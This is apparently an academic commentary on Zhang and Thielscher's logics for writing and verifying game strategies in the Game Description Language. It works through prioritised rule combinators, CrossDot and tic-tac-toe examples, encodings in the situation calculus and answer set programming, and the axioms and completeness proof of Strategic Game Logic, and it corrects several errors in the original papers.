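- r₁ △ r₂ △ … △ rₘ recommends at w the moves on which r₁, …, rₖ all agree, where k is the largest number for which there is such a move. If r₁ recommends nothing at w, neither does the combination.

Brackets make no difference to ▽, because any way of bracketing the list still reads it from left to right. They do make a difference to △. Zhang and Thielscher show it with three rules in a single state:

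| Rule | Moves recommended |
|---|---|
| r₁ | a₁, a₂ |
| r₂ | a₂, a₃ |
| r₃ | a₁, a₃ |
| r₁ △ r₂ △ r₃ | a₂ |
| r₁ △ (r₂ △ r₃) | a₁, a₂ |

In the flat list, a₂ is the only move that both r₁ and r₂ recommend, and r₃ is ignored because applying it would leave no moves. With the brackets, combining r₂ and r₃ first leaves only a₃, which r₁ doesn't recommend, so both of r₁'s moves remain. Bracketing to the left can also change the result. If r₂ recommends nothing, the flat list stops at r₂ and leaves a₁ and a₂, but (r₁ △ r₂) △ r₃ skips r₂ and applies r₃, which leaves only a₁.

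Whether a combination is complete or deterministic follows from its parts:

| Combination | It is complete if | It is deterministic if |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ ▽ r₂ | r₁ or r₂ is complete | r₁ and r₂ are both deterministic |
| r₁ △ … △ rₘ | r₁ is complete | r₁ is deterministic |

Each proof takes one line. For example, △ preserves completeness because r₁ △ r₂ recommends a move wherever r₁ does. The bottom right entry adds little, because a deterministic r₁ leaves △ nothing to narrow, and the combination equals r₁. Similarly, rules placed after a complete rule in a ▽ list have no effect, so a designer puts the catch-all rule last and then narrows the result with △. If the first strategy is functional, neither connective changes it.

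In this paper, ▽ and △ are macros defined outside the logic. A rule may nest them in each other, but φ → (ψ₁ ▽ ψ₂) is not a rule. Zhang and Thielscher's 2015 logic has axioms, and two-place versions of both macros can be defined within its language.

### The link to qualitative choice logic

Zhang and Thielscher took the idea for ▽ from *Qualitative Choice Logic* (Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre, 2004). That logic adds to propositional logic an "ordered disjunction" of A and B, which means A if possible, and otherwise at least B. In the formulation in *Choice Logics and Their Computational Properties* (Bernreiter, Maly and Woltran, 2021), an assignment of truth values satisfies the ordered disjunction of two atoms a and b to degree 1 if it makes a true, to degree 2 if it makes only b true, and otherwise not at all. The preferred assignments are those with the lowest degree. If one ranks the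 legal moves in a state in the same way, ▽ recommends the moves with the lowest degree.

The 2014 paper leaves open whether △ would fit into such a logic. Bernreiter and colleagues also treat a close relative of △, ordered conjunction, for which it is best to satisfy both parts and acceptable to satisfy only the first. On a longer list, the degree depends on how many parts an assignment satisfies before the first one it fails, so the moves of lowest degree are the ones that a flat △ list recommends. But ordered conjunction is associative and △ is not. Degrees record second-best options, whereas a bracketed △ passes on only the surviving moves. In the table above, r₂ △ r₃ returns a₃ with no record that a₂ was the next best move.

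### Building a player for CrossDot

CrossDot shows how a designer gets from rough advice to a strategy that always names one move. Three simple rules for player i do most of the work, with "some box" again short for a finite disjunction:

```
fill_next      for some empty box j, a neighbour holds i's mark, and does(a(i,j))
fill_isolated  for some empty box j with 1 < j < m, both neighbours are empty, and does(a(i,j))
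fill_any       for some empty box j, does(a(i,j))

combined  =  fill_next ▽ fill_isolated ▽ fill_any
```

Every legal move fills an empty box, so fill_any is complete, and therefore so is combined. It isn't deterministic. On an empty line of four boxes it offers boxes 2 and 3. To break ties, let up_to(t) be the rule does(a(i,1)) ∨ … ∨ does(a(i,t)), "fill one of the first t boxes". Then

thoughtful = combined △ up_to(m) △ up_to(m−1) △ … △ up_to(1).

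Each step forbids one more box from the right. The process stops when the next step would leave no move, so only the leftmost box allowed by *combined* remains. *Thoughtful* is therefore functional, because it inherits completeness from *combined* and the narrowing leaves exactly one move.

Bracketing the tail of the list, up_to(m) △ … △ up_to(1), would change the result here. The tail is itself a strategy, "fill the leftmost empty box", and on four empty boxes it recommends box 1. If the tail is grouped first, it conflicts with combined, which recommends box 2 or 3, so the tie-break has no effect and boxes 2 and 3 both remain recommended.

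### Playing for a pair

To define what a strategy for player i achieves, Zhang and Thielscher remove from the game every move by i that the strategy doesn't recommend. They say the resulting game *complies* with the strategy. If terminal → wins(i) holds throughout this game, the strategy guarantees a win. This is the report's opening definition of a guarantee, applied to a specific written strategy instead of the claim that some strategy exists. The test is meaningful only if the strategy is complete. If player 1 follows a strategy that never recommends a move, no play reaches a terminal state, so "every terminal state is a win" is true only because there are no terminal states to check.

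With k = 2 and more than two boxes, a first player who follows the thoughtful strategy always wins. The line is empty at first, so fill_next doesn't apply, and the player starts with the leftmost isolated box, which is box 2. Then fill_next recommends box 1 if it is free and box 3 otherwise, as in the winning plan given earlier.

The second player does badly with the same strategy, even against an opponent who mechanically fills the leftmost empty box:

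```
× _ _ _     player 1 fills the leftmost box
× _ • _     thoughtful picks the leftmost isolated box
× × • _     player 1 fills the leftmost box and wins
```

The paper states this result for every m above 2, but it needs m to be at least 4. With three boxes, the opponent's first cross leaves no isolated box, so thoughtful defaults to fill_any, which happens to block in box 2, and the game is a draw.

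The fault lies in fill_isolated, which ignores the threat in box 2. The repair is a rule about what the opponent could do next:

defence: for every box j, ○(does(a(−i,j)) ∧ ○wins(−i)) → does(a(i,j)),

where −i is the opponent. If the opponent could win on the next turn by filling box j, fill it now. In effect, the rule recommends exactly those moves after which the opponent has no immediate win. Zhang and Thielscher put it in front:

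cautious = (defence △ up_to(m) △ … △ up_to(1)) ▽ thoughtful.

Against a player who always fills the leftmost empty box, a second player using the cautious strategy answers box 1 with box 2, box 3 with box 4, and so on until the line is full and the game ends in a tie.

The defence rule prevents the loss, but it can also give up a forced win, which the paper doesn't mention. When there is no threat, defence recommends every legal move, and the tie-break picks the leftmost box. The ▽ therefore applies thoughtful only when defence recommends nothing, by which point the opponent has two threats at once and it's too late to block both. In four-box CrossDot, a first player who follows cautious opens in box 1, and the opponent can then tie by replying in box 2, although the first player could have forced a win.

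△ would have been the better tool. Narrow defence by combined first, break ties afterwards, and keep thoughtful only as the fallback:

((defence △ combined) △ up_to(m) △ … △ up_to(1)) ▽ thoughtful.

With k = 2, the combined strategy again opens in box 2 as first player and wins, because a winning move always passes the defence test. As second player, it still draws against an opponent who always fills the leftmost empty box, because defence leaves only one move there and the combined strategy can't remove it.

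### Never losing when three or more are needed

For k above 2, Zhang and Thielscher do combine the rules with △, for the reason just given. The new ingredient is a rule for staying close to the opponent:

```
beside_opponent  =  (fill an empty box directly left of an opponent's mark)
                    ▽ (fill an empty box directly right of one)

passive_defence  =  ((defence △ beside_opponent) ▽ fill_any) △ up_to(m) △ … △ up_to(1)
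```

A player who follows passive_defence never loses, whoever starts and whatever the opponent does. The proof for k = 3, with the strategy in the hands of player 2, rests on an invariant. Whenever it is player 1's turn, every cross on the line

- (a) has a dot beside it or stands at an end of the line, and
- (b) has no empty box directly to its left.

Under these conditions player 1 can't make three in a row with the next cross. If the new cross would be the right end of the line, the middle cross of the three had a cross on one side, an empty box on the other and no dot, which (a) forbids. If it would be the middle or left end, the cross to its right had an empty box on its left, which (b) forbids.

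The invariant holds on the empty line. Now let player 1 put a cross in box v. Since v was empty, box v+1 doesn't hold a cross, by (b). There are three cases for box v−1.

If it holds a dot, or if v is box 1, the new cross already satisfies both conditions, and player 2's reply can't make either one false.

If box v−1 holds a cross, the box to its right was empty before the new cross went into box v, so by (a) the cross in v−1 has a dot on its left or is in box 1. Player 1 can then complete three in a row only by filling box v+1. If that box exists and is empty, defence requires player 2 to fill it or win at once, and filling it puts a dot to the right of the new cross.

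If box v−1 is empty, it is the only empty box on the line that is directly left of a cross, so beside_opponent selects it. Defence does not conflict with this choice, because v−1 is the only box where player 1 might threaten to win. Player 2 fills v−1, and the new cross satisfies (a) and (b).

The same argument works for the first player, with the marks exchanged. The invariant holds after the opening move because there are no opposing marks on the line. Zhang and Thielscher instead argue that the first player can move at random and then copy the second player's strategy. Their argument shows that the first player has some strategy that never loses, and the direct argument shows that passive_defence is one.

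Their step from k = 3 to longer lines is also too quick. They reason that a strategy that stops three in a row stops any longer row. But the defence rule mentions winning, and what counts as winning depends on k, so the same formula plays differently in a different game. Suppose player 1 fills boxes 2, 6 and 7 in turn, and player 2 answers the first two crosses in boxes 1 and 5:

`• × _ _ • × × _ …`

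With k = 3, defence makes player 2 fill box 8. Without that rule, beside_opponent and the tie-break would choose box 3, and player 1 would win. The paper uses this case to show why the rule matters. With k = 4 there is no immediate threat, so player 2 follows passive_defence and fills box 3, and player 1 gets three in a row by filling box 8. If there is a box 9, player 2 then fills it.

The claim still holds if we replace (a) in the invariant with "player 1 cannot complete a winning line with the next move" and keep (b). By (b), an unbroken row of crosses can grow only to the right, except at the new cross, whose left neighbour player 2 is about to fill. There is never more than one threat at a time, and the same case analysis works for every k above 2.

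None of this helps a player to win. The strategy has no attacking rule, and the paper invites the reader to add some.

### Strategy rules in the situation calculus

A general player would want to compute with such rules as well as prove things about them by hand. The situation calculus, a long-established way to reason about actions in ordinary predicate logic, needs few additions to hold them. It has a constant s₀ for the initial situation and a term Do(a,s) for the situation after action a in s. Holds(p,s) says that p is true in s, and Poss(a,s) says that a is possible there. Zhang and Thielscher translate each formula into a condition on an action A and a situation S. The formula does(a) becomes A = a, legal(a) becomes Poss(a,S), and ○φ says that φ holds in Do(A,S) for all next actions A′. With two rules, the connectives become:

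```
(r₁ ▽ r₂)[A,S]  =  r₁[A,S]  ∨  ( r₂[A,S] ∧ ¬∃A′ r₁[A′,S] )

(r₁ △ r₂)[A,S]  =  ( r₁[A,S] ∧ r₂[A,S] )
                   ∨  ( r₁[A,S] ∧ ¬∃A′ (r₁[A′,S] ∧ r₂[A′,S]) )
```

The part that begins ¬∃A′ compares the move in question with moves the player isn't making. GDL lacked this comparison when the task was to win if possible and otherwise to avoid losing. The translation is linear in the length of the rule.

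The translation's clause for ○ contains a slip. Under the definition of Sᵢ(φ), the *whole* formula must hold on every continuation, but the translation attaches "for all next actions" to each ○ separately. This makes no difference for ○wins(1). In the defence rule, however, ○ appears in the "if" part, which then requires every possible next action to fill box j. That is false in any game with more than one action, so the translated rule allows every move. Moving the quantifier to the front of the formula fixes this.

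With the rules translated, let Strat(A,S) say that some player's strategy allows A in S. Two axioms generate every situation that can arise if all players keep to their strategies:

```
Strategic(s₀)
Strategic(S) ∧ Strat(A,S)  →  Strategic(Do(A,S))
```

The possible results of the game are the situations that are both strategic and terminal.

### Playing against an assumed strategy

A player may also hold beliefs about how the opponent plays. Zhang and Thielscher let Strat describe only the opponents' moves, as player i believes them to be, and define the situations that i can win:

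```
Wins(i,S)  →  Win(S)
Turn(i,S) ∧ ∃A ( Poss(A,S) ∧ Win(Do(A,S)) )      →  Win(S)
¬Turn(i,S) ∧ ∀A ( Strat(A,S) → Win(Do(A,S)) )    →  Win(S)
```

On its own turn, player i needs one possible action that leads to a winnable situation. On another player's turn, every action that the assumed strategy allows must lead to one. If Strat allows all legal moves, this is the usual minimax search and Win means a guarantee. The last line also needs the condition that the game isn't over. Without it, a tie counts as a win when player i fills the last box, because it is formally the opponent's turn and the opponent has no moves.

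CrossDot with eight boxes and k = 3 shows what a belief is worth. Player 2 cannot guarantee a win, because player 1 could follow passive_defence. Suppose, though, that player 2 believes that player 1 always fills the leftmost empty box. Then player 2 can take boxes 3, 6, 7 and 8 in that order:

```
× _ • _ _ _ _ _
× × • _ _ • _ _
× × • × _ • • _
× × • × × • • •
```

Box 3 breaks up the crosses, so player 1 has only two separate pairs when player 2 completes three dots in a row. Win is true for player 2 from the first reply onwards. The derivation guarantees this only if the belief is true. If player 1 turns around and fills box 7 after seeing the dot in box 6, the plan fails, and player 2 cannot work out from the axioms how likely that is.

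### The same rules as an answer set program

In answer set programming (ASP), a solver searches for the models of a logic program, called answer sets. The program can describe a game so that each answer set is one complete play. All facts carry a time stamp T. One rule makes the solver choose exactly one action per step, and constraints, which are rules with an empty conclusion, throw away the plays that break them. Adding a strategy takes one more constraint. This is a slightly tidied part of Zhang and Thielscher's program, with both players following fill_next ▽ fill_any:

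```
1 { does(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T), not terminal(T).
:- does(A,T), not legal(A,T).
:- does(A,T), not strat(A,T).

strat(A,T) :- fill_next(A,T).
strat(A,T) :- fill_any(A,T), not exists_fill_next(T).
exists_fill_next(T) :- fill_next(A,T).

fill_next(a(I,J),T) :- legal(a(I,J),T), holds(p(I,J-1),T).
fill_next(a(I,J),T) :- legal(a(I,J),T), holds(p(I,J+1),T).
fill_any(a(I,J),T)  :- legal(a(I,J),T).
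```

The second `strat` rule encodes the priority by allowing fill_any only when fill_next recommends no move. The answer sets are exactly the plays that comply with both strategies. To test a claim such as "player 1 always wins", one can add a constraint that discards every play player 1 wins and check whether any answer set remains.

Brewka's *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* adds preferences to ASP by allowing the ordered disjunction of qualitative choice logic in the conclusions of rules. That system ranks whole answer sets, which here would mean ranking whole plays, but ▽ has to choose separately in each state, and plain "not" can do this without any new constructs.

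The encoding covers only rules without ○, which excludes defence. To determine whether defence recommends box 2, the program must check what the opponent could do after box 2, and also after box 3 if the rule sits under a ▽ or △. An answer set doesn't contain all these possibilities because it describes a single line of play.

Zhang and Thielscher sketch two ways out and develop neither. One is regression, which uses the axioms to replace a statement about the next state by an equivalent one about the present. In CrossDot, ○p(i,j) is equivalent to p(i,j) ∨ does(a(i,j)). With k = 2, this turns ○wins(1) into

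for some j: (p(1,j) ∨ does(a(1,j))) ∧ (p(1,j+1) ∨ does(a(1,j+1))),

which the encoding can handle. The other is to let one answer set hold several sequences of actions side by side, as earlier work had done to prove what players know in a game.

### Is checking a rule as hard as solving the game?

Verifying a strategy might take as much work as finding one, an objection that Zhang and Thielscher largely concede. They say their language can describe any finite game with perfect information, so verifying a strategy like "try any possible action to win" amounts to solving the game, which is EXPTIME-complete for Go under Japanese rules. They doubt that a general complexity analysis would mean much, because Chinese and Japanese Go have nearly the same rules but very different complexity.

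I think the paper's own definitions concede too much, since solving a game and checking a written rule are different problems.

In ATL, deciding whether a player can force a win means considering both players' choices. A written strategy fixes one player's moves, so checking it only requires searching the opponent's choices for a play that ends badly for that player. For game descriptions without variables, this search needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE) because it stores little more than the current state, whereas deciding whether a forced win exists is EXPTIME-complete. If a rule in the strategy contains ○, working out each recommendation also requires examining continuations, but only as many steps ahead as the formula has nested ○s.

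In a game like CrossDot, where marks never disappear, a false claim about a strategy without ○ can always be refuted by one losing play of at most m moves. Fixing one player's strategy also leaves far fewer plays to check. To check thoughtful as first player with k = 2, a program has to look at m − 1 plays, one for each reply to the opening. With fifteen boxes, two players can fill the line in about 1.3 trillion orders, but if player 2 follows passive_defence, player 1's choices generate at most 15 × 13 × 11 × … × 1 plays, about two million.

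The objection does hold for writing the rule. "Choose a move from which you can still force a win" has no short formula in this language, since ○ covers a fixed number of steps ahead and also quantifies over the player's own later moves. The expressiveness theorem gives a formula that lists the right move for every position, but producing that list means solving the game. Short rules like fill_next take little computation to check because someone has already worked out the idea behind them.

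Even two million plays settle the question only for fifteen boxes, and both encodings work on one board size at a time, but the invariant covers lines of every length. Zhang and Thielscher prove it with a mathematical argument about their language, because the 2014 paper gives no rules of inference for deriving it within the language.

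## A proof system for strategies

In 2015, Zhang and Thielscher introduced Strategic Game Logic (SGL), which keeps the propositional form of GDL and adds axioms and rules of inference. It was the first system for GDL that is both sound (it proves only formulas that hold in every game) and complete (it proves all of them). They hoped that a general player could use it to put strategies together and then prove, from the rules of the game, how those strategies behave.

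### Truth at a state and a move

In SGL a formula has a single meaning, whereas in the 2014 language it had one meaning as a description of play and another as a strategy. An SGL formula is true or false at a pair (w,a), where w is a state and a is the action that some player is about to take there. The strategy it represents is the set of legal moves at which it is true. For example, the rule "mark the centre" is the conjunction of "the centre is empty" and does(a), where a is the player's action of marking the centre.

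This removes an oddity of the older reading, under which φ ∨ ψ could recommend a move that neither φ nor ψ recommended. Now φ ∨ ψ is true at a pair only if φ or ψ is true at that pair.

Facts about the position, including legal(b), depend on w alone, and does(b) is true if b is a. Three operators let a formula refer to other moves, other states or a changed game:

| Operator | Reading | True at (w,a) if |
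|---|---|---|
| `[b]φ` | after b | φ is true in the state that b leads to, whichever action comes next |
| `⌊b⌋φ` | if b were chosen | φ is true at (w,b) |
| `⟦α⟧φ` | if play were restricted to α | φ is true at (w,a) once every legal move at which α is false has become illegal |

Suppose x is about to take a corner of an empty tic-tac-toe board, and let b be the action of x marking the centre. Then `[b]turn(o)` is true, because after b it would be o's turn. `⌊b⌋turn(o)` is false, because considering a move doesn't change whose turn it is. `⌊b⌋does(b)` is true, even though x is about to take a corner.

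The models assign a next state to every action in every state, even to illegal actions. Legality is therefore one more fact about a position, and `[b]φ` is true or false even if no player is allowed to take action b.

Since ⌊c⌋ lets a formula compare a move with the moves a player isn't making, ▽ and △ become ordinary formulas, with c ranging over all actions:

```
α ▽ β  =  α ∨ ( β ∧ ⋀_c ⌊c⌋¬α )
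α △ β  =  α ∧ ( ⋁_c ⌊c⌋(α ∧ β)  →  β )
```

A move satisfies α ▽ β if it satisfies α, or if it satisfies β and no move satisfies α. A move satisfies α △ β if it satisfies α and, whenever some move satisfies both, also satisfies β. Both connectives can now appear anywhere in a formula, even inside an implication. But each takes only two formulas, so a longer △ list needs brackets, which can change the result.

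### The opponent's next move

The operator ○, "in the next state", is now an abbreviation too:

```
○φ  =  ⋁ₐ ( does(a) ∧ [a]φ )
```

○φ means that φ holds after the action about to happen, whichever action is taken after that. This is what one expects for facts about the board, but not for statements about the choice somebody makes in the next state. For example, ○does(b) requires every possible next action to be b, so it is false in any game with two or more actions.

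This breaks one of the paper's own strategies. For the mk-games, Zhang and Thielscher combine four rules, in order of priority: mark the centre; win at once if possible; prevent an immediate loss; mark any empty cell. They carry over the rule that prevents a loss from CrossDot, where it worked. For player t and every cell (i,j), it reads

○(does(a(−t,i,j)) ∧ ○wins(−t)) → does(a(t,i,j)).

In 2014, ○ moved one step along a particular play, and that play contained a particular reply. In SGL the "if" part contains ○does(b) and is therefore always false, which makes the implication always true. The rule allows every move. Take this position, with x to move:

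```
o · ·
o x x
· · ·
```

Only a mark in the bottom left corner stops o from winning, but the printed rule allows all five empty cells. Because the printed rule always allows some move, ▽ never reaches the fourth rule.

The repair is to replace "the opponent does b next" by "b is legal next and would win":

○(legal(a(−t,i,j)) ∧ `[a(−t,i,j)]`wins(−t)) → does(a(t,i,j)).

If t leaves open a cell where the opponent could win, the "if" part is true for that cell and the "then" part is false, so the rule rejects the move. If t fills the cell, the opponent can no longer legally mark it, and the move satisfies the rule. In the position above, only the bottom left corner passes. The same method fixes the 2014 strategy of leaving an opponent no option but b. It replaces ○does(b) with the condition that b is the only legal action in the next state.

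### The axioms

Apart from the propositional tautologies (A1), the axioms that don't mention strategies are these, with p standing for any fact of the position other than legality:

```
A2  ¬(does(a) ∧ does(b))   if a ≠ b        C1  ⌊b⌋p ↔ p
A3  ⋁ₐ does(a)                             C2  ⌊b⌋legal(a) ↔ legal(a)
A4  ¬[a]initial                            C3  ⌊b⌋does(a) ↔ (a = b)
A5  terminal → ¬legal(a)                   C4  ⌊b⌋¬φ ↔ ¬⌊b⌋φ

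C5  ⌊b⌋(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ⌊b⌋φ ∧ ⌊b⌋ψ
B1  [a](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ [a]φ ∧ [a]ψ               C6  ⌊a⌋⌊b⌋φ ↔ ⌊b⌋φ
B2  ¬[a]φ ↔ [a] ⋁_b ⌊b⌋¬φ                  C7  ⌊a⌋[b]φ ↔ [b]φ
```

Group A defines a game: exactly one action happens at a time, no action leads back to an initial state, and no player has a legal move once the game is over. Group B covers the operator `[a]`, read "after a". In most modal logics of deterministic actions, ¬`[a]`φ is equivalent to `[a]`¬φ. Here φ may also depend on the next choice, so B2 replaces `[a]`¬φ with the statement that some choice after a makes φ false. Group C covers changing the choice without changing the position.

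A5 is false in any game that has a legal move in a terminal state. The paper's definition of a game doesn't exclude such games, so the definition must forbid these moves for the proof system to be sound. The mk-games already meet this condition, because their fourth axiom makes a move legal only if the game isn't over.

The inference rules are modus ponens (from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ) and three rules for inferring `[a]φ`, `⌊a⌋φ` and `⟦α⟧φ` from any theorem φ. To prove something about a particular game, one adds its axioms to the generic ones. For example, Zhang and Thielscher use the mk-game axioms to derive that if it is x's turn, it will be o's turn next and x's again after that.

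The argument that no cell of tic-tac-toe ever holds both marks, whose steps GDL could not carry out, now goes through one step at a time. Write "both" for p(x,1,1) ∧ p(o,1,1). Two formulas are provable:

```
initial → ¬both
¬both ∧ ⋁ₐ (legal(a) ∧ does(a))  →  ○¬both
```

The first formula follows from the empty opening board. For the second, suppose that cell (1,1) would hold both marks after the move. By the mk-game's fifth axiom, each mark is either there already or placed by the current action. A single action can't place both marks (A2), and by ¬both, they are not both there already. So one mark is in the cell and the current action adds the other, but then the cell was not empty and the move was illegal.

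The condition about legality is necessary because the mk-game axioms also hold for illegal actions, and under the fifth a nought could be placed on top of a cross. Proving that no match ever reaches such a position requires induction on the length of the match, and SGL has no "always" operator to state this conclusion.

### Removing the strategy operator

The axioms for ⟦α⟧ have a model in public announcement logic, a logic of how knowledge changes when everybody hears a true statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) presents it with an operator `[F!]G`, "after the announcement of F, G is true". To evaluate it, one deletes every possible world in which F is false and looks at G in what remains. So-called reduction axioms push the operator inwards until it disappears. With K for "the agent knows", they line up with SGL's axioms like this:

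| Public announcements | Strategies |
|---|---|
| `[F!]p ↔ (F → p)` | D1: `⟦α⟧p ↔ p` |
| `[F!]¬G ↔ (F → ¬[F!]G)` | D4: `⟦α⟧¬φ ↔ ¬⟦α⟧φ` |
| `[F!](G ∧ H) ↔ [F!]G ∧ [F!]H` | D5: `⟦α⟧(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ⟦α⟧φ ∧ ⟦α⟧ψ` |
| `[F!]K G ↔ (F → K[F!]G)` | D7: `⟦α⟧[a]φ ↔ [a]⟦α⟧φ` |
| `[F!][G!]H ↔ [F ∧ [F!]G !]H` | D8: `⟦α⟧⟦β⟧φ ↔ ⟦α ∧ ⟦α⟧β⟧φ` |

No entry in the strategy column has an "if α" condition, because a game can be restricted to α even when the current move violates α. Public announcement logic needs a corresponding condition because nobody can truthfully announce something false. A variant by Gerbrandy and Groeneveld, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, is closer to strategy restriction. It keeps all the worlds and deletes only the links to worlds where F is false.

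Strategies need three more axioms. The operator leaves does(a) alone (D3) and changes places with ⌊b⌋ (D6), and the one for legality does the real work:

D2: ⟦α⟧legal(a) ↔ legal(a) ∧ ⌊a⌋α.

After the restriction, a is legal if it was legal before and α would be true if the player chose it. For an example, let α be x's rule "mark the centre", let b be the action of marking it, and take any action a:

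```
⟦α⟧[a]legal(b)
  ↔  [a]⟦α⟧legal(b)                      by D7
  ↔  [a]( legal(b) ∧ ⌊b⌋α )              by D2
  ↔  [a]( legal(b) ∧ centre is empty )   by C1 and C3–C5
  ↔  [a]legal(b)                         since b is legal only if the centre is empty
```

If b is any action other than marking the centre, ⌊b⌋α is a contradiction and the whole formula is false, as it should be, because the restriction forbids b.

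These axioms also imply that ⟦α⟧ affects a formula only where the formula mentions legality, which is less than its reading suggests. Since wins(x) depends only on the marks, ⟦α⟧○○○wins(x) is equivalent to ○○○wins(x), whatever α is. The restricted game still has a next state for each forbidden move, and `[a]` still refers to that state. To state that x wins on the next move by following α, one has to write ⟦α⟧(legal(a) → `[a]`wins(x)) for every action a, meaning that if a is legal in the restricted game, it leads to a win.

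So the strategy operator adds no expressive power, but it can make formulas much shorter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some formulas of public announcement logic are exponentially shorter than any equivalent without announcements. SGL's axioms lengthen formulas similarly when applied mechanically. D2 replaces each mention of legality with a copy of α, so if α mentions legality twice, each further nested restriction roughly triples the formula.

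### Completeness by forgetting the action

The usual way to prove a modal logic complete is to build one large model from the logic's own formulas. The model's states are the maximal consistent sets, which are consistent sets of formulas that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. The key step is to prove the truth lemma, that a formula is true at a state exactly when it belongs to that set. If a formula isn't a theorem, its negation belongs to some maximal consistent set, so the formula is false at that state.

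In SGL this doesn't work, because truth depends on a state *and* an action. By A2 and A3, every maximal consistent set contains does(a) for exactly one a, so it describes both a position and the action chosen there. If each set were a state, the empty board would appear as several states, one in which x is about to take the centre, another in which x is about to take a corner, and so on. One therefore has to separate the position from the choice.

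Zhang and Thielscher start from a normal form. Every formula φ is provably equivalent to a disjunction

(χ₁ ∧ does(a₁)) ∨ (χ₂ ∧ does(a₂)) ∨ …

with one part for each action, where the χs contain no does. Each χ is unique up to provable equivalence. It gives the condition on the position under which φ would be true if a player chose that action, so it amounts to ⌊aᵢ⌋φ. For "mark the centre", χ is "the centre is empty" for the action of marking the centre and a contradiction for every other action. For ○wins(x), the χ that belongs to a is `[a]`wins(x).

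To *forget* the action in φ is to drop the does parts and keep the disjunction χ₁ ∨ χ₂ ∨ …, which means that some choice would make φ true here. For example, forgetting the action turns "mark the centre" into "the centre is empty". The idea comes from Lin's earlier work on forgetting variables, which substitutes "true" and then "false" for the variable and joins the results with "or". Applying this substitution directly in SGL would give wrong results. For different a and b, ⌊b⌋does(a) is false everywhere, but substituting "true" for does(a) makes it true. Using the normal form avoids this error because it reduces the formula to a contradiction first, and forgetting the action in a contradiction leaves a contradiction.

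Two maximal consistent sets now count as the same state if they agree after forgetting, that is, if they contain the same does-free formulas. A state of the new model is a class of such sets, with exactly one member for each action. The action a leads from one class to the only class that contains every does-free ψ for which `[a]ψ` belongs to the first. The truth lemma is now that φ is true at a class and an action a exactly when φ belongs to the member of that class that contains does(a). Zhang and Thielscher outline the proof by induction on φ. When the induction reaches a formula that begins with ⟦α⟧, they use D1 to D8 to remove the operator, as in the proof for public announcement logic.

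Completeness guarantees that every valid formula has a proof, but it doesn't limit the proof's length. *A Path in the Jungle of Logics for Multi-Agent Systems* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2017) proves that deciding whether a formula of modal GDL has a model is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Any formula that isn't a theorem therefore has a short piece of evidence against it. The paper translates GDL into a logic of agency and then flattens the tree of possible plays, so that each course of events becomes a single world with facts such as "p at step 2".

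They attribute the low complexity to GDL's inability to describe the next state without naming the action that leads to it. A formula with ○ abbreviates one that names every action. Tic-tac-toe has 18 actions, nine for each player, so ○φ written out in full contains φ 18 times, and five nested ○s contain it about 1.9 million times. Looking a few moves ahead in SGL therefore takes a lot of computation, even though the problem is in NP for the written-out formula.

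### Proving that a rule always has a move

A formula counts as a strategy of player i if its normal form involves only i's actions. Zhang and Thielscher express the two properties that a designer wants as formulas to prove from the axioms of the game, with a and b ranging over i's actions:

```
complete:        ⋁ₐ legal(a)  →  ⟦α⟧ ⋁ₐ legal(a)
deterministic:   ⟦α⟧ ⋀ ¬( legal(a) ∧ legal(b) )     for all different a and b
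```

A strategy α is complete if a player who has a legal move still has one after the restriction to α. It is deterministic if the restriction never leaves more than one. For "mark any empty cell" in an mk-game, D2 turns ⟦α⟧legal(a) into legal(a) ∧ ⌊a⌋α, and ⌊a⌋α reduces to "the cell that a marks is empty". The game's legality axiom already includes that condition, so the restriction removes none of the player's legal moves and the strategy is complete. "Mark the centre" is deterministic because ⌊a⌋α is a contradiction for every action a except marking the centre.

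The paper then restates the 2014 results on how ▽ and △ preserve these properties, but the results on completeness are false under the new definitions. The strategy α ▽ β uses β only if α is true of no action, legal or illegal. Suppose b is the only legal move in the game. Then does(b) is complete, so does(a) ▽ does(b) should be complete as well. But does(a) is true of the illegal action a, so ▽ does not move on to does(b), and the combination recommends no legal move. △ also fails to preserve completeness in this game, since does(a) ∨ does(b) is complete but combining it with does(a) by △ leaves only a. The claims about determinism still hold despite the illegal moves.

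In 2014 the problem couldn't arise, since Zhang and Thielscher defined ▽ and △ on sets of legal moves. It might look like a technicality, but it affects their combined strategy for tic-tac-toe once one repairs the rule that prevents a loss. In this position x is to move and o threatens to win in two places, at the left of the middle row and at the bottom right:

```
o x x
· x ·
o o ·
```

Suppose the centre is taken, x can't win at once, and o has two threats that x can't stop with one move. The third rule, the one against immediate loss, should then recommend nothing, and ▽ should move on to the last rule, "mark any empty cell". But an illegal action in which o moves out of turn and completes a row satisfies the third rule, because the game is then over and o has no legal winning move. ▽ therefore never reaches the last rule, and the combined strategy leaves x without a move.

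Adding the condition "x makes a legal move" to every rule fixes this. ▽ and △ then behave for two rules as they did in 2014, and the stated results hold.

### What it takes to implement a goal

The paper's relation for success is "α implements φ". It requires three formulas to be provable from the axioms of the game:

```
initial     →  ⟦α⟧ ⋁ₐ legal(a)
¬terminal   →  ⋀ₐ ⟦α⟧( legal(a) → [a]( terminal ∨ ⋁_c legal(c) ) )
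terminal ∧ α  →  φ
```

Play can start under α, every move that α allows either ends the game or leaves some player another move that α allows, and φ holds at the end. Zhang and Thielscher interpret this to mean that a complete path exists from the start to a terminal state where φ is true. They note that to verify their own strategy, a player must guess the other player's strategy and combine both into α, which makes verification much more complex, especially if the aim is a winning strategy.

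α must include a guess about o's strategy because ⟦α⟧ restricts every player. If α is a strategy for x alone, every move by o becomes illegal, and the game cannot continue after x's opening. However, a proof based on a guess about one opponent does not apply to a different one. The natural solution is to let o's half of α be "any legal move". A proof would then cover every opponent, as a guarantee requires.

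But the third formula can't provide such a proof. If α includes legality, as it must for ▽ to work, then α is false in every terminal state by A5, so the formula is trivially true for any φ. A strategy that always loses would then count as implementing a win, as long as play never got stuck. Without legality, the formula is too strong. Suppose φ is "o has not won" and o's half of α is "mark any empty cell". On some finished boards, o has won and a cell is still empty. There α is true of o's marking that cell, so the formula fails, even if x's strategy never lets the game reach such a board.

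One can get a proper guarantee from SGL with an invariant J, a description of the positions that play under α can reach:

```
initial → J
J ∧ α ∧ ⋁ₐ (legal(a) ∧ does(a))  →  ○J
J ∧ terminal → φ
```

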